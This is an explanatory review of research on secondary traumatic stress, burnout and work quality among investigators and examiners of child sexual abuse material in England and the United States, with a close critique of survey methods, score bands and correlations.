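# Secondary traumatic stress and job performance among investigators of child abuse material

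## The work, its psychological risks and how they are measured

Police forces in many countries employ people whose job includes looking at child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes images, videos and other records of the sexual abuse of children. Investigators run the cases, forensic examiners search the phones and computers that police seize, and analysts grade the material found. Researchers often survey all three groups together and call them all "investigators". According to *Correlates of intimate relationship satisfaction among investigators of child sexual abuse material*, the 61 Internet Crimes Against Children (ICAC) task forces in the United States have over 7,000 investigators and examiners. Some analysts work outside the police, including at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets CSAM taken off the internet. Its analysts assess every report by hand.

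Most research on investigators of child abuse material is about whether viewing it harms them. Much less is about how good their judgments are and whether those judgments get worse when they are suffering. Answering these questions requires knowing what judgments they make.

### From a seized device to the courtroom

Procedures differ between countries. England's are fairly well documented because a team of social scientists spent several years observing the digital forensics units of four English police forces. *Dirty Work?* (Wilson-Kovacs, Rappert and Redfern, 2021) draws on 270 hours of observation to describe how examiners cope with the material. *Evincing Offence* (Rappert, Wilson-Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) traces how the contents of a device become evidence.

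A case often begins when an internet platform reports suspected CSAM to a clearing house in the United States. The clearing house sends British leads to the National Crime Agency, which forwards them to a local force. Officers there assess the danger that the suspect poses to children and seize devices. Software can scan the devices for signs of CSAM, but officers still have to choose which ones to send for examination, and since 2016 the four forces have allowed only three per case. Officers who select only some devices can miss evidence of abuse. Officers told Rappert and colleagues about a suspect who pointed out the device that held his collection, so police took nothing else. Four years later police arrested him again, seized everything, and found evidence on one computer that he had abused his own child before the first arrest.

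At the forensic unit, technicians make an exact copy of each device, and an examiner works on the copy. Most examiners in the four units were civilians, and over 80 per cent of their casework concerned CSAM. Software compares the files with the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID), which UK police have used since December 2014, by matching their hashes, short strings of characters computed from each file that are the same for identical copies. A file earns a "trusted" grade in CAID once three separate police forces have given it the same grade. After that, nobody needs to view it again when it appears in another case, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*. One force said that a case of 10,000 images, which used to take up to three days, could now take an hour, according to the Home Office's *Child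 abuse image database (CAID)* (2024). However, the examiners whom Wilson-Kovacs and colleagues interviewed regarded the database as a guide that makes mistakes, and they spent a good deal of time checking its matches for false positives and borderline entries.

New files have no match, so a person must look at them. Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues (2017), in *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material*, separate two decisions that come before grading, which are whether the image shows a child (in British law, anyone under 18) and whether it is "indecent", the legal term. If the answer to both is yes, the person assigns Category A, B or C, with A the most serious. Trained officers still do the grading, now with help from a classifier (a program that sorts images by learned patterns). Age is hard to judge when the victim is an older adolescent, and the lower boundary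 of Category C is vague.

Officially, the examiner extracts the images, the police officer in charge of the case grades them, and the examiner confirms the grades. The fieldwork found that examiners sometimes did the grading themselves, because viewing 50,000 images can take an officer two days at a unit that may be a long drive away, some officers had never seen such material, and a few refused to look at it. Rappert and colleagues call this risky, since an examiner could fail to recognise a suspect or victim whom the investigating officer would know. Even under the official procedure, the examiner knows the officer's grade when checking it, which is a weaker safeguard than blind review, where the second person grades the image without knowing the first grade. Staff also admitted that the rest of a collection could influence how they graded a single image, although the rules require them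 to grade each image on its own.

Grading overlaps with the search for victims. Officers consider whether each new image suggests that the suspect has abused the child in person or is close to whoever made the image. CAID has tools that match faces, objects, places and school uniforms, but people have to follow up the leads these produce. The National Crime Agency shares images of identified victims with police abroad through Interpol.

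The last step is the report for court, which gives the number of images in each category and describes three examples from each, including the victim's apparent age and any visible distress. One examiner said that these descriptions affected him more than the images did. Prosecutors decide on charges from the descriptions and should look at the images only when strictly necessary, and judges seldom need to see them. If the defence disputes a child's age, the jury decides, without expert evidence. For suspects whom police assess as low-risk, the Crown Prosecution Service allows a charging decision once officers have graded 250 Category A images, or 1,000 images where there are none in Category A. In most cases, then, nobody later in the process compares the grade with the image, so an error by the first two or three people may well remain uncorrected at sentencing.

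### What the work can do to a person

Online child abuse investigators routinely see or hear the abuse itself, which investigators of conventional cases seldom do. According to *Practices and Policies Around Wellness*, police find cases with child victims very distressing because they may struggle to keep an emotional distance, think of their own children, or feel that they or society failed to protect the child. The resulting harm has several names, and Duran and Woodhams (2022) note in *Impact of Traumatic Material on Professionals in Analytical and Secondary Investigative Roles* that researchers use some of them interchangeably. The names do have different meanings, though, as the example of Marta, an invented examiner, can show.

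Secondary traumatic stress is a set of symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), including intrusion, avoidance and arousal, that come from exposure to what happened to someone else. For example, after Marta grades a long video with sound, she has intrusive memories of it, hearing parts of it on the drive home for weeks. She shows avoidance by taking a longer route so that she doesn't pass a school, and arousal by sleeping badly and startling when a door slams.

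Vicarious trauma is a lasting change in how someone sees themselves, others and the world. An investigator who sleeps well and no longer hears sounds from the material in her head may still have come to assume that any man who is kind to her daughter wants something, and have stopped letting the girl stay with friends. *An exploration of the personal experiences of digital forensics analysts* (Strickland, Kloess and Larkin, 2023) treats vicarious trauma as a change in thinking, distinct from the symptoms of secondary traumatic stress. Several of the seven British analysts interviewed for the study described this kind of mistrust, and guilt about it.

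Burnout is exhaustion, cynicism and a reduced sense of being effective, caused by chronic work stress. For example, an investigator whose unit loses two staff while its backlog doubles may be tired before the day starts, no longer care how her cases turn out, and think her reports make no difference. Burnout does not require exposure to abuse material, so she could have developed it examining spreadsheets in fraud cases.

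Compassion fatigue is harder to define. Strickland and colleagues trace the term to an earlier name for secondary traumatic stress, which covered exhaustion, hypervigilance, avoidance and numbing in people who help the traumatised. One of Marta's colleagues might use it for her bad spring, or for a later period when she is worn out and feels nothing for the children in her cases. When a study reports compassion fatigue, the questionnaire is a better guide than the term to what was measured.

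PTSD is a psychiatric diagnosis whose criteria are directly relevant to this job. The fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, recognises four kinds of qualifying exposure: living through the event, witnessing it in person, learning that it happened to a close relative or friend, and repeated or extreme exposure to its "aversive details". The manual's examples of the last kind include police officers who repeatedly encounter details of child abuse. Exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures does not count unless it is work related. Epocrates' *DSM-5-TR Diagnostic Criteria for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2024) shows that the manual's later text revision keeps this exception.

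So Marta's exposure qualifies, but a member of the public who stumbled on the same video would not qualify by this route. To be diagnosed with PTSD, she would also need to have enough of the symptoms for more than a month, and they would have to cause her real distress or difficulty in daily life. Most of the figures on investigators come from surveys, which cannot establish whether someone has PTSD.

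### The Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale

Many of those surveys use the Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale (STSS), which Brian Bride and colleagues developed for social workers. It has 17 items, and respondents rate how often they had each symptom in the past seven days, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). According to *Impact of occupational death trauma on burnout among mental health professionals*, five items concern intrusion, seven avoidance and five arousal. Total scores run from 17, for someone with no symptoms, to 85.

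Suppose Marta fills it in during her bad spring. Her five intrusion answers are 3, 3, 2, 3 and 3, which make 14. Her avoidance answers, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, make 17, and her arousal answers, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 2, make 15. Her total is 46. *Latent structure of secondary traumatic stress, its precursors, and effects* and *Cross-cultural adaptation and reliability of the inventory of vicarious posttraumatic growth* use the same score bands but different labels at the top, so the label for her score depends on the paper.

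| STSS total | Label in *Latent structure of secondary traumatic stress, its precursors, and effects* | Label in *Cross-cultural adaptation and reliability of the inventory of vicarious posttraumatic growth* |
|---|---|---|
| 17–27 | little or none | very little or none |
| 28–37 | mild | mild |
| 38–43 | moderate | moderate |
| 44–48 | high | severe |
| 49–85 | severe | extreme |

Marta has "high" stress by one set of labels and "severe" stress by the other. A claim that some percentage of investigators have severe secondary traumatic stress may therefore refer to those who score 44 to 48 or to those who score 49 and above, so it is worth checking which range is meant. The top band also starts lower than its name suggests, since a person who gives the middle answer to every question scores 51, which is within it.

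The scale fits this workforce imperfectly. Its instruction and eight of its items refer to exposure through clients, as *Validity, Reliability, and Factor Structure of the Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale-French Version* points out, and examiners have no clients. Researchers adapt the wording for other settings. *Prevalence and severity of secondary traumatic stress and optimism* gives the example of an emergency room, where "client" became "patient". The items also follow the DSM-IV symptom list, so they lack the separate group for changes in thinking and mood that DSM-5 added. A person whose main trouble is a more negative view of other people could therefore score fairly low.

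### The Maslach scales

The standard questionnaire for burnout is the Maslach Burnout Inventory. Respondents state how often they have certain feelings about their job, from never to every day, and their answers give three separate scores. The first scale measures emotional exhaustion. The second measures depersonalisation, a cold or detached attitude to the people one serves, which the version for general occupations replaces with cynicism about the work. The third measures personal accomplishment, or professional efficacy in the general version. High scores on the first two scales and low scores on the third are signs of burnout.

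The three dimensions of burnout (exhaustion, cynicism and efficacy) are scored separately and do not always rise and fall together. An investigator might score high on exhaustion, low on cynicism and high on efficacy, meaning she is very tired but still believes in the job. In a study that reports only "burnout", the term may refer to exhaustion alone.

Burnout may also have different causes from trauma symptoms. In the earlier research that Duran and Woodhams review, trauma symptoms came from the material, while burnout came from heavy caseloads and short deadlines. Some studies found a clear link between secondary traumatic stress and time spent on disturbing material, but no link with workload. A heavier caseload usually brings more exposure, so the two are hard to separate in a working unit.

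A high efficacy score means that Marta feels effective. It contains no information on whether she graded last week's images correctly.

### Evidence about performance

Researchers can learn about the quality of the work itself in four ways, which differ a great deal in what they prove.

Researchers can measure judgments directly by giving several people the same images and comparing their answers. Kloess and colleagues had five coders work independently on images from one closed case and calculated kappa, a statistic that measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce. Agreement does not establish accuracy, because two people can make the same mistake. Testing accuracy requires a known right answer, which is often missing for age because police never identify many of the victims. Even so, these comparisons are the only kind of evidence that comes from the judgments themselves.

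Supervisors' ratings are an even less direct measure of job performance. A team leader knows who meets deadlines and writes clear reports, but will not notice that an image was graded wrongly without viewing it again.

Self-ratings of performance are easier to collect but are weaker evidence. Among the 40 analysts and other support staff whom Duran and Woodhams interviewed in Britain, continental Europe and Canada, some said that pressure of work had lowered their productivity. They were describing their output, and they attributed the drop to workload, not to the material. Some experienced staff also said they could no longer tell whether the material affected them, which makes them poor judges of their own decline. Some of the English examiners had a reason not to disclose problems, because they saw counselling and one-to-one meetings as checks on whether they could do the job.

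The last kind of evidence is whether investigators leave or intend to leave. Departures are easy to count and harm a unit, which loses years of experience with each trained examiner, but they are a poor measure of judgment. One English examiner realised that she knew the family of a victim in her case, and despite support she soon moved to a post without examination work. Nothing in the account suggests that her work was poor. Other examiners leave because private firms compete for their skills.

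Existing research focuses heavily on how investigators feel. Lundmark, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Wellbeing Among Police Personnel Investigating Online Child Sexual Abuse*, found 33 studies from 2008 to 2024. Fifteen of the surveys measured traumatic stress, five measured burnout and two covered plans to leave. The review lists no measures of accuracy or consistency, partly because it excluded studies that did not address wellbeing, such as the work of Kloess and colleagues. As a result, there is very little evidence in the largest body of data on this workforce about how well investigators make judgements.

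Twenty of the 33 studies were cross-sectional surveys, which question each participant once. Such surveys can show how common symptoms are among respondents and which factors occur together, but not which came first. For example, Lundmark and colleagues report that investigators with more secondary traumatic stress were also more inclined to leave. The symptoms may make people want to leave, people who already want to leave may find the material harder to bear, or an overloaded unit may cause both. Surveys of current staff can also miss the people worst affected by the job, who may have left already. This healthy worker effect can make the remaining staff look healthier than the full group of people who have done the work. It also makes reports that stress falls with experience hard to interpret, because people may get used to the material, or those who could not may have left. Distinguishing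 between these two explanations would require a study that follows the same people over several years, including after they leave.

This research is also relevant to people who oversee AI systems, whose judgment developers use to check or train those systems. Some overseers must read or view deeply disturbing inputs and decide whether, and how badly, each one breaks a rule. Wilson-Kovacs and colleagues observe that similar duties are increasingly common and suggest that the experience of forensic examiners is relevant to them. Investigators have been sorting such material for years, under written legal categories and with a second person checking, and researchers have surveyed their health since 2008. If trauma symptoms make investigators' grading less reliable, AI developers have reason to fear the same of their overseers, whose errors could pass into the systems they are supposed to correct.

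## A federal computer forensics laboratory in the United States, 2010

Before 2010, researchers studying how viewing CSAM at work affects people relied on interviews. One team interviewed 14 investigators in Canada, and another researcher interviewed 12 team supervisors in Britain. Both heard about intrusive thoughts and isolation, but so few interviews cannot show how common such problems are. Perez, Jones, Englert and Sachau (2010) instead gave standard questionnaires to the staff of a federal computer forensics laboratory in the United States. They described their study as the first to measure burnout and secondary traumatic stress in people whose jobs require them to view such images.

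### The staff and the survey

The laboratory had 33 eligible investigators, a mix of sworn agents and civilian contractors with expertise in computer science, and 28 (85 per cent) took part. They spent seven or eight hours a day searching computers and other devices for evidence in criminal and counterintelligence cases. Most computers held between zero and 10,000 relevant images, and a few held more than 100,000. Perez and colleagues estimated that an investigator assigned to CSAM cases saw at least 25,000 disturbing images a year, or about 100 per working day, and thought the true figure was higher. Some of these images showed extreme violence or adult sexual activity, because suspects who collect CSAM often collect other material.

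The researchers had each employee seal the consent form in one envelope and the questionnaire in another with no name on it. People who did not want to take part sealed blank forms, so a supervisor could not tell who had answered. This probably made the answers franker. The English examiners described earlier, who saw counselling as a check on their fitness for the job, might well have held back in a survey that their managers could trace.

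The questionnaire contained the STSS, the general version of the Maslach inventory and three questions about plans to leave the agency or change roles. The researchers also wrote their own questions about trust, relationships and protectiveness towards children. They measured exposure by the number of CSAM cases a person had worked on, how long the person had worked with disturbing material, and how long ago they first saw it in the job. People had worked on an average of 52 cases, but the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 62, so a few must have worked on far more than the rest.

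### Symptoms and burnout

The mean STSS score was about 36 (the paper's text and table differ slightly), near the top of the mild band. Five people (18 per cent) had moderate scores and another five had high ones. The standard deviation was 18, which is large on a scale that starts at 17. Some staff had almost no symptoms and a few had very many, so few people scored near the average.

Perez and colleagues simplified the cut-offs from Bride's *Prevalence of Secondary Traumatic Stress among Social Workers* (2007). They counted scores above 38 as moderate and scores above 49 as high, whereas Bride calls 49 and over "severe". He based his bands on usable replies from 282 licensed social workers in one southern state, roughly the top quarter of whom scored 38 or more and the top 5 per cent 49 or more. If the laboratory's 28 staff had resembled those social workers, about seven would have scored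 above the lower cut-off and one or two above the upper one. The actual numbers were ten and five. Chance could easily produce ten instead of seven. The five high scores are less likely to be due to chance, since that would happen only about once in a hundred samples of 28 if the true rate were 5 per cent.

Bride also proposed a score of 38 as a cut-off for probable PTSD. He checked it against a second way of scoring the same questionnaire, which requires enough symptoms of each type, rather than against clinicians' diagnoses. Even by that method, his figures imply that about a third of the social workers who scored 38 or more did not meet the requirement. The ten investigators above the cut-off therefore had a worrying number of symptoms, but some of them probably did not have PTSD.

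On the burnout inventory, 15 people (54 per cent) scored in the high range for exhaustion, 12 (43 per cent) in the high range for cynicism, and five (18 per cent) in the low range for professional efficacy. Average exhaustion and cynicism were higher than in any of the nine occupational samples in the inventory's manual.

These ranges are not clinical thresholds, however. *MBI Cutoff Caveat*, from the inventory's publisher, Mind Garden, explains that the inventory's developers set the ranges by splitting a large reference population into thirds, and removed the cut-offs in 2016 because they had no diagnostic validity. About a third of the reference population would count as highly exhausted by definition, so the laboratory's 54 per cent should be compared with 33 per cent, not zero. Likewise, with 18 per cent in the low range for efficacy, the laboratory had a smaller share of people who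 felt ineffective than the reference population did.

The staff were tired and often cynical, but most still believed that they did the job well. Perez and colleagues attribute this belief to the staff's feeling that they were helping to protect people from serious crimes.

### How much 28 people can establish

The survey is close to a full count of this laboratory. If none of the five people who did not reply had scored above 38, the rate would have been 30 per cent, and if all five had, 45 per cent. Generalising to similar laboratories is much less secure. Ten of the 28 respondents (36 per cent) had at least moderate symptoms, and the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from roughly 21 to 54 per cent.

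A few people can also shift the percentages considerably in a sample this small. Gundermann's (2015) master's thesis *Created Equal?*, which Perez supervised, compares four groups of professionals who see disturbing material. One of them appears to be this same laboratory, as the number of people, the staff mix and the sealed envelopes all match. Gundermann puts 29 per cent of that group in the moderate to high range, not 36 per cent, a gap that a difference of two people would account for.

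The average is uncertain too. With 28 people and a standard deviation of 18, its 95 per cent interval runs from about 29 to 43. Perez and colleagues' staff scored higher than a sample of forensic interviewers of abused children, whose mean was 34.2, and they suggest that seeing and hearing the abuse may be worse than hearing a child describe it. That may be true, but a two-point gap is far too small to support it.

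The same caution applies to the correlations. A correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two measures have no linear relationship. The correlation between STSS score and time spent working with disturbing material was .39. To find its interval, one first converts r to a quantity with a roughly normal distribution, using the Fisher transformation:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] = ½ ln(1.39 / 0.61) ≈ 0.41

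The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), which for 28 people is 1/√25, or 0.2. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range from 0.02 to 0.80, which converts back to .02 to .67 for r. The true relationship could be anywhere from almost nothing to quite strong. The table shows the same calculation for the other main results.

| Measure compared with STSS score | r | Approximate 95% interval |
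|---|---|---|
| Time working with disturbing material | .39 | .02 to .67 |
| Number of CSAM cases | .14 | −.25 to .49 |
| Intention to leave or change roles | .51 | .17 to .74 |
| Protectiveness towards children and family | .63 | .34 to .81 |
| Distrust of people in general | .81 | .63 to .91 |
| Supportive relationships outside work | −.50 | −.74 to −.16 |

The intervals in the first two rows overlap too much to conclude that years in the work do harm and the number of cases does not. Years and case counts are also both crude measures of exposure. One case might involve a handful of images and another 100,000, while time in the work also tracks age, seniority and years of dealing with the same management.

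Perez and colleagues also ran multiple tests, which raises the chance of a false positive. They calculated 12 correlations between three measures of exposure and four outcomes (the STSS and the three burnout scales). Three were statistically significant, all at about .40, just above the roughly .37 needed with 28 people. Chance alone would produce fewer than one significant correlation on average, so there may be a real association, but the finding needed to be replicated in other groups.

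Later theses from the same university did not replicate this finding. Harms (2011), in *The Dirty Work Of Law Enforcement*, found that neither the number of cases nor time in the work was related to secondary traumatic stress or burnout among federal officers. Gundermann found no significant relationship between exposure and secondary traumatic stress among military special agents or among military lawyers and judges. The only significant links with burnout in those two groups were that lawyers and judges who had worked on more cases were less cynical and felt more effective. These samples were also small (Gundermann had about 40 agents and 26 lawyers and judges), so they do not rule out a modest effect. Among the agents, the correlation between symptoms and time since first exposure was .26, which is consistent with both no effect and the laboratory's result. Among the lawyers and judges,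 it was −.23.

The link with distrust is much firmer, as even the bottom of its interval is .63, but part of it comes from overlap between the questions. The STSS includes questions about having little interest in being around others and expecting something bad to happen, and the distrust scale includes one about finding it hard to trust others enough to make friends. People who agree with the STSS questions will tend to agree with the distrust question. The distrust question also begins "As a result of my work", so anyone who agrees with it is also attributing their distrust to their work.

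Supportive relationships could protect investigators, or symptoms could damage those relationships. The written answers contain evidence for the second possibility: 18 per cent of the staff said that they had withdrawn from family and friends because of the work, and one reported being too burned out and depressed to join in. A few had partners who resented the job. Morales (2012), in *Someone Who Understands*, also found that law enforcement officers with more support had fewer negative outcomes, which makes the association more credible but does not establish its direction.

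### Images, workload and the missing comparison group

The survey covered a single laboratory and had no comparison group. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out law enforcement work in general as the cause of the symptoms and burnout. A comparison with fraud examiners in the same building, under the same managers and with similar backlogs, would have helped a great deal in testing this.

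Gundermann's thesis partly fills this gap. The military special agents had a mean STSS score of 24.6, about 12 points below the laboratory staff, but a large group of civilian federal officers averaged 35.6 and the military lawyers and judges 36.2, nearly the same as the laboratory staff. Gundermann had expected a difference between people who only see recorded material and people who also meet victims or suspects. However, the laboratory staff and the agents, both of which the thesis placed in the first category, were further apart than any other two groups. Something other than the type of exposure probably explains much of the variation. All four groups saw disturbing material at work, so the thesis does not show how staff with no exposure would have scored.

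When Perez and colleagues asked what was hardest about the job, 46 per cent of the staff named the images and 32 per cent named workload or management. When they asked what the agency could do to help, the most common request was a reduced workload (25 per cent), followed by job rotation (21 per cent) and more concern from management (18 per cent). Perez and colleagues suggest that ordinary job stress may matter more to investigators than traumatic material does, and cite a survey of Israeli police during a violent uprising in which officers rated poor pay and workload as more stressful than horrible sights.

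Their own survey could not test this because it had no measure of workload or support from managers beyond the written comments. Neither exhaustion nor low efficacy rose with any of the three measures of exposure, as one would expect if burnout came mainly from backlogs and management. With so few people, though, the lack of a correlation is weak evidence.

Perez and colleagues still recommended reducing exposure, for example by limiting time in the role, which this agency did not do. After the survey, the agency began using software to match files against a database of known images, which reduces how much investigators have to view. Perez and colleagues also called for studies that assess people before they start the work and follow them over time. Craun, Bourke and colleagues (2014) later ran a three-year survey of investigators at a federal law enforcement agency, a step towards that design.

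### Feeling effective and being effective

The survey did not measure how well the laboratory's staff did their work. Perez and colleagues did not collect error rates, case turnaround times or supervisors' ratings, and did not ask two people to examine the same device. The closest measure was the efficacy scale, which includes statements such as "I can effectively solve the problems that arise in my work" and records only how effective people feel.

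Gundermann's figures, apparently for the same group, do provide slight evidence of a link between distress and performance. Staff with more symptoms of secondary traumatic stress tended to rate their own efficacy lower (r = −.51), as did more exhausted staff (r = −.40). They may really have been working less well, or they may have judged themselves more harshly, as distressed people often do, while working as accurately as everyone else.

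One of the STSS's 17 items could have given a further clue about job performance, because it asks about difficulty concentrating, which matters to someone searching thousands of files. Among Bride's social workers, 27 per cent reported this difficulty at least occasionally. Perez and colleagues combined all the items into a single score because the three groups of symptoms rose and fell almost together, so the paper does not show how many investigators had trouble concentrating. The laboratory may have had better evidence in its own records, since one employee complained of managers that "time and production are all that count for them", which suggests that somebody was tracking output.

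## Large surveys of the American task forces

The federal laboratory's 28 staff were too few to settle whether people who view more CSAM have more symptoms. Later researchers turned to the ICAC task forces, whose email lists reach investigators and examiners across the United States. Bourke and Craun published the first large survey of task force staff in 2014, with more than 600 respondents. Brady analysed answers from 433 people for *Crimes Against Caring* (2017). Seigfried-Spellar compared 129 people in different roles for *Assessing the Psychological Well-being and Coping Mechanisms of Law Enforcement Investigators* (2017). A University of New Hampshire team has published several papers analysing 500 responses from 2021, so much of the detailed evidence comes from that one survey.

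The researchers all recruited volunteers through online invitations. Larger samples reduce chance error, but they don't correct for differences between people who reply and people who don't. The researchers also used much the same mailing lists, so some people may have answered more than one survey. Agreement between these surveys is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between surveys of separate workforces would be.

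### Support, overload and denial

Brady did his fieldwork in May 2012, according to slides in Forensic Focus' *Vicarious trauma* (2025). He sent an online survey to two email lists, one for task force members and one for forensic interviewers, who question children about suspected abuse. The slides list 443 responses from task force members, ten more than the published analysis included.

Among the task force staff, secondary traumatic stress and burnout were higher in people who often saw disturbing material, had little support from their organisation or felt overwhelmed. Brady also found that staff who often used positive ways of coping had fewer symptoms of trauma and burnout, and more compassion satisfaction, which is the satisfaction people get from helping others.

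*Trauma behind the keyboard* (Gewirtz-Meydan, Mitchell and O'Brien, 2024) cites Bourke and Craun's work and the three-year survey by Craun and colleagues for a correlation between coping by denial and higher trauma scores. Denial may prolong symptoms, as some clinical research on avoidance suggests, but people with severe symptoms may also have more reason to deny them.

### The New Hampshire survey

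The New Hampshire team recruited 698 people between July and December 2021. They advertised at two online task force meetings, on the task force email list and at training courses, and wrote to former trainees with "forensic" in their job title. *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material* (Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues, 2023) covers the 500 who had seen CSAM at work and had answered at least 85 per cent of the questions. Of these, 88 per cent worked in the task force programme and 63 per cent worked for local agencies.

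This was a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach and willing to answer. The response rate cannot be calculated because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. The invitation also said the study was about the impact of exposure to CSAM, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge could have attracted unusually resilient or unusually troubled people.

The team had planned to recruit investigators who do not handle CSAM as a comparison group but dropped the plan because of the pandemic, according to the project's final report, *A Study of Trauma and Resiliency among Forensic Examiners Investigating Child Pornography* (Mitchell Lema, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024). The survey can therefore only compare people who see more of the material with people who see less. Perez and colleagues' study at the federal laboratory has the same limitation.

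In a typical month, about 18 per cent of participants viewed CSAM nearly every day, 21 per cent on more than half the days and 54 per cent on several days. In a typical month, 16.8 per cent saw 10,000 or more still images, 11.6 per cent saw 5,000 or more videos and 29 per cent saw some live-streamed material. Twenty-two per cent often saw violent material, and 49 per cent often saw material with sound. Forty-five per cent had worked on these cases for three years or less.

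The team measured mental health with three short questionnaires. Four questions covered depression and anxiety over the past two weeks, and seven statements covered well-being, including one about having a lot to be proud of. Another four questions covered post-traumatic symptoms over the past month: reliving a stressful experience, avoiding reminders of it, feeling cut off from others, and irritability or aggression. Those four questions came from a longer checklist that follows the DSM-5 criteria for PTSD.

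Before answering the questions about post-traumatic stress, participants thought of a recent stressful experience and said whether it involved CSAM, another case, something else at work or something outside work. The analysis combined all 500 participants regardless of their answer, so a score could reflect a divorce or a shooting. Average scores were low, ranging from 0.6 to 1.3 for the four symptoms in the 2024 paper by Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues, which apparently scores each question from 0 to 4. Mitchell and colleagues did not estimate how many participants probably had PTSD, so their results cannot be compared with the 36 per cent of laboratory staff who had at least moderate symptoms on the STSS.

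### A weak link with exposure

Mitchell and colleagues tested whether each measure of exposure was linked to each of the three outcomes. Time spent working on CSAM cases, days per month spent viewing and the number of still images had no significant link with any outcome. Of the 12 types of content, only frequent viewing of violent material was linked to more post-traumatic symptoms (standardised β = 0.09).

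A standardised coefficient is the expected change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when the predictor rises by one standard deviation. Post-traumatic scores had a standard deviation of 2.78, so the expected change is:

0.09 × 2.78 ≈ 0.25 points

Suppose that Marta, the invented examiner, sees violent material two standard deviations more often than a colleague. The model would predict that she scores half a point higher on a measure where participants' scores ran from 3.25 to 16.25, a difference too small to notice in practice. With only one predictor, β equals the correlation coefficient r, and r² is the share of the variation that the predictor accounts for. Here that is 0.09², or less than 1 per cent.

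The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from just above 0 to about 0.18, calculated with the same Fisher method as the laboratory's results. The coefficient rose slightly, to 0.10, when Mitchell and colleagues controlled for other factors, such as agency support and drinking after work.

The number of tests is another reason for caution. Mitchell and colleagues compared five measures of the amount of exposure and 12 types of content with three outcomes, which makes 51 tests. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce two or three significant results on average. They found two. One was the link between violent material and trauma symptoms. The other, which their summary of the findings leaves out, was a link between seeing 5,000 or more videos a month and depression or anxiety (β = 0.10). The first link is plausible, but this survey is weak evidence for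 it.

The New Hampshire survey is stronger evidence against a large effect of the amount of material viewed. It found a correlation of −.01 between symptoms and time spent on CSAM cases, with an interval from about −.10 to .08. At the federal laboratory, the correlation between symptoms and time spent working with disturbing material was .39, with an interval from .02 to .67. The questionnaires differ, but if long service strongly increased symptoms among people still in the job, a sample of 500 should have been large enough to detect it.

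Brady's results are harder to reconcile with this, since he found more symptoms among people who often saw disturbing material. If his participants judged for themselves what counted as disturbing, those in distress may have reported seeing more of it. Investigators in other countries have also given conflicting answers about exposure.

Viewing CSAM could still be harmful despite these results. Everyone in the New Hampshire analysis had seen some, and symptoms might depend more on whether a person sees any at all, or on one particular video, than on the monthly total. The healthy worker effect could also hide harm, as could distressed people moving to cases with less viewing.

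The final report also divides participants into five groups with similar exposure and symptoms. Two groups had high exposure, one with few symptoms (70 people) and one with many (49). Two had low exposure, again one with few symptoms (142) and one with many (66). So 41 per cent of people in the high-exposure groups had many symptoms, compared with 32 per cent in the low-exposure groups. A further 201 people had average exposure and few symptoms, so symptoms did not rise steadily with exposure. (The groups add up to 528 people, although the main analysis had 500.)

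### Respect, control and preparation

Working conditions were more clearly linked to mental health than exposure was. The table gives standardised coefficients from Mitchell and colleagues, not adjusted for other factors. A negative figure in the first two columns means fewer symptoms, a positive figure in the last column means better well-being, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

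| Characteristic | Depression and anxiety | Post-traumatic symptoms | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days per month viewing CSAM | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 or more still images a month | 0.08 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| 5,000 or more videos a month | 0.10* | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Violent material | −0.04 | 0.09* | 0.00 |
| Material with sound | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Preparation before first exposure | −0.09* | −0.07 | 0.11* |
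| Respect for CSAM staff in the agency | −0.19* | −0.23* | 0.20* |
| Control over assigned work | −0.19* | −0.16* | 0.19* |
| Learning how cases end | −0.13* | −0.16* | 0.20* |
| Officer wellness programme | −0.21* | −0.14* | 0.17* |

Participants who received some preparation before their first exposure reported slightly better mood and well-being, but not significantly fewer post-traumatic symptoms. The differences in mood and well-being disappeared once Mitchell and colleagues adjusted for the other factors. Only 29 per cent of participants reported any preparation, whereas 57 per cent of the commanders and affiliated investigators surveyed for *Practices and Policies Around Wellness* said their agencies provided some.

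The associations with respect held up better after adjustment. People who felt that their agency respected CSAM staff still had fewer post-traumatic symptoms (β = −0.12) and slightly better well-being. Officer wellness programmes, which offer staff mental health support, were still linked to all three outcomes, most strongly to depression and anxiety (−0.16). These effects are also small, and only the −0.12 and −0.16 are larger in magnitude than the adjusted figure for violent material (0.10).

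Low mood can darken a person's view of their employer, including how respected they feel. Participants also reported their symptoms and whether they felt respected in one sitting, which tends to inflate the correlation between the two. This problem should be smaller for wellness programmes, since participants are more likely to report accurately whether one exists, whatever their mood. Even so, an agency that funds such a programme may also have better managers, more staff or shorter backlogs. The final report states of agencies' wellness practices that "they are working", but a cross-sectional survey cannot establish that, as the report acknowledges in its limitations.

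### Investigators, examiners and people who do both

In a small agency, the officer who examines the devices may also interview the suspect and meet the family. Seigfried-Spellar surveyed task force members between May and November 2014 to see whether doing both jobs was harder than doing one. Her sample contained 71 investigators, 20 examiners and 38 people who did both.

She measured secondary traumatic stress with a 17-item PTSD checklist, reworded to ask about CSAM cases. Scores range from 17 to 85, as on the STSS, but the two questionnaires have different cut-offs. Forty-two per cent of people who were both examiners and investigators scored 30 or more, which she treated as positive for PTSD, compared with 30 per cent of examiners and 22 per cent of investigators. Differences this large between the three groups would arise by chance about one time in ten.

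A score of 30 is also a low threshold. Someone who gives the second-lowest of the five answers to 13 questions and the lowest answer to the other four would reach it. These percentages are therefore not rates of PTSD, and it is not fair to compare them with the 14.2 per cent that Mitchell and colleagues quote, from a review of many studies, for PTSD among police in general.

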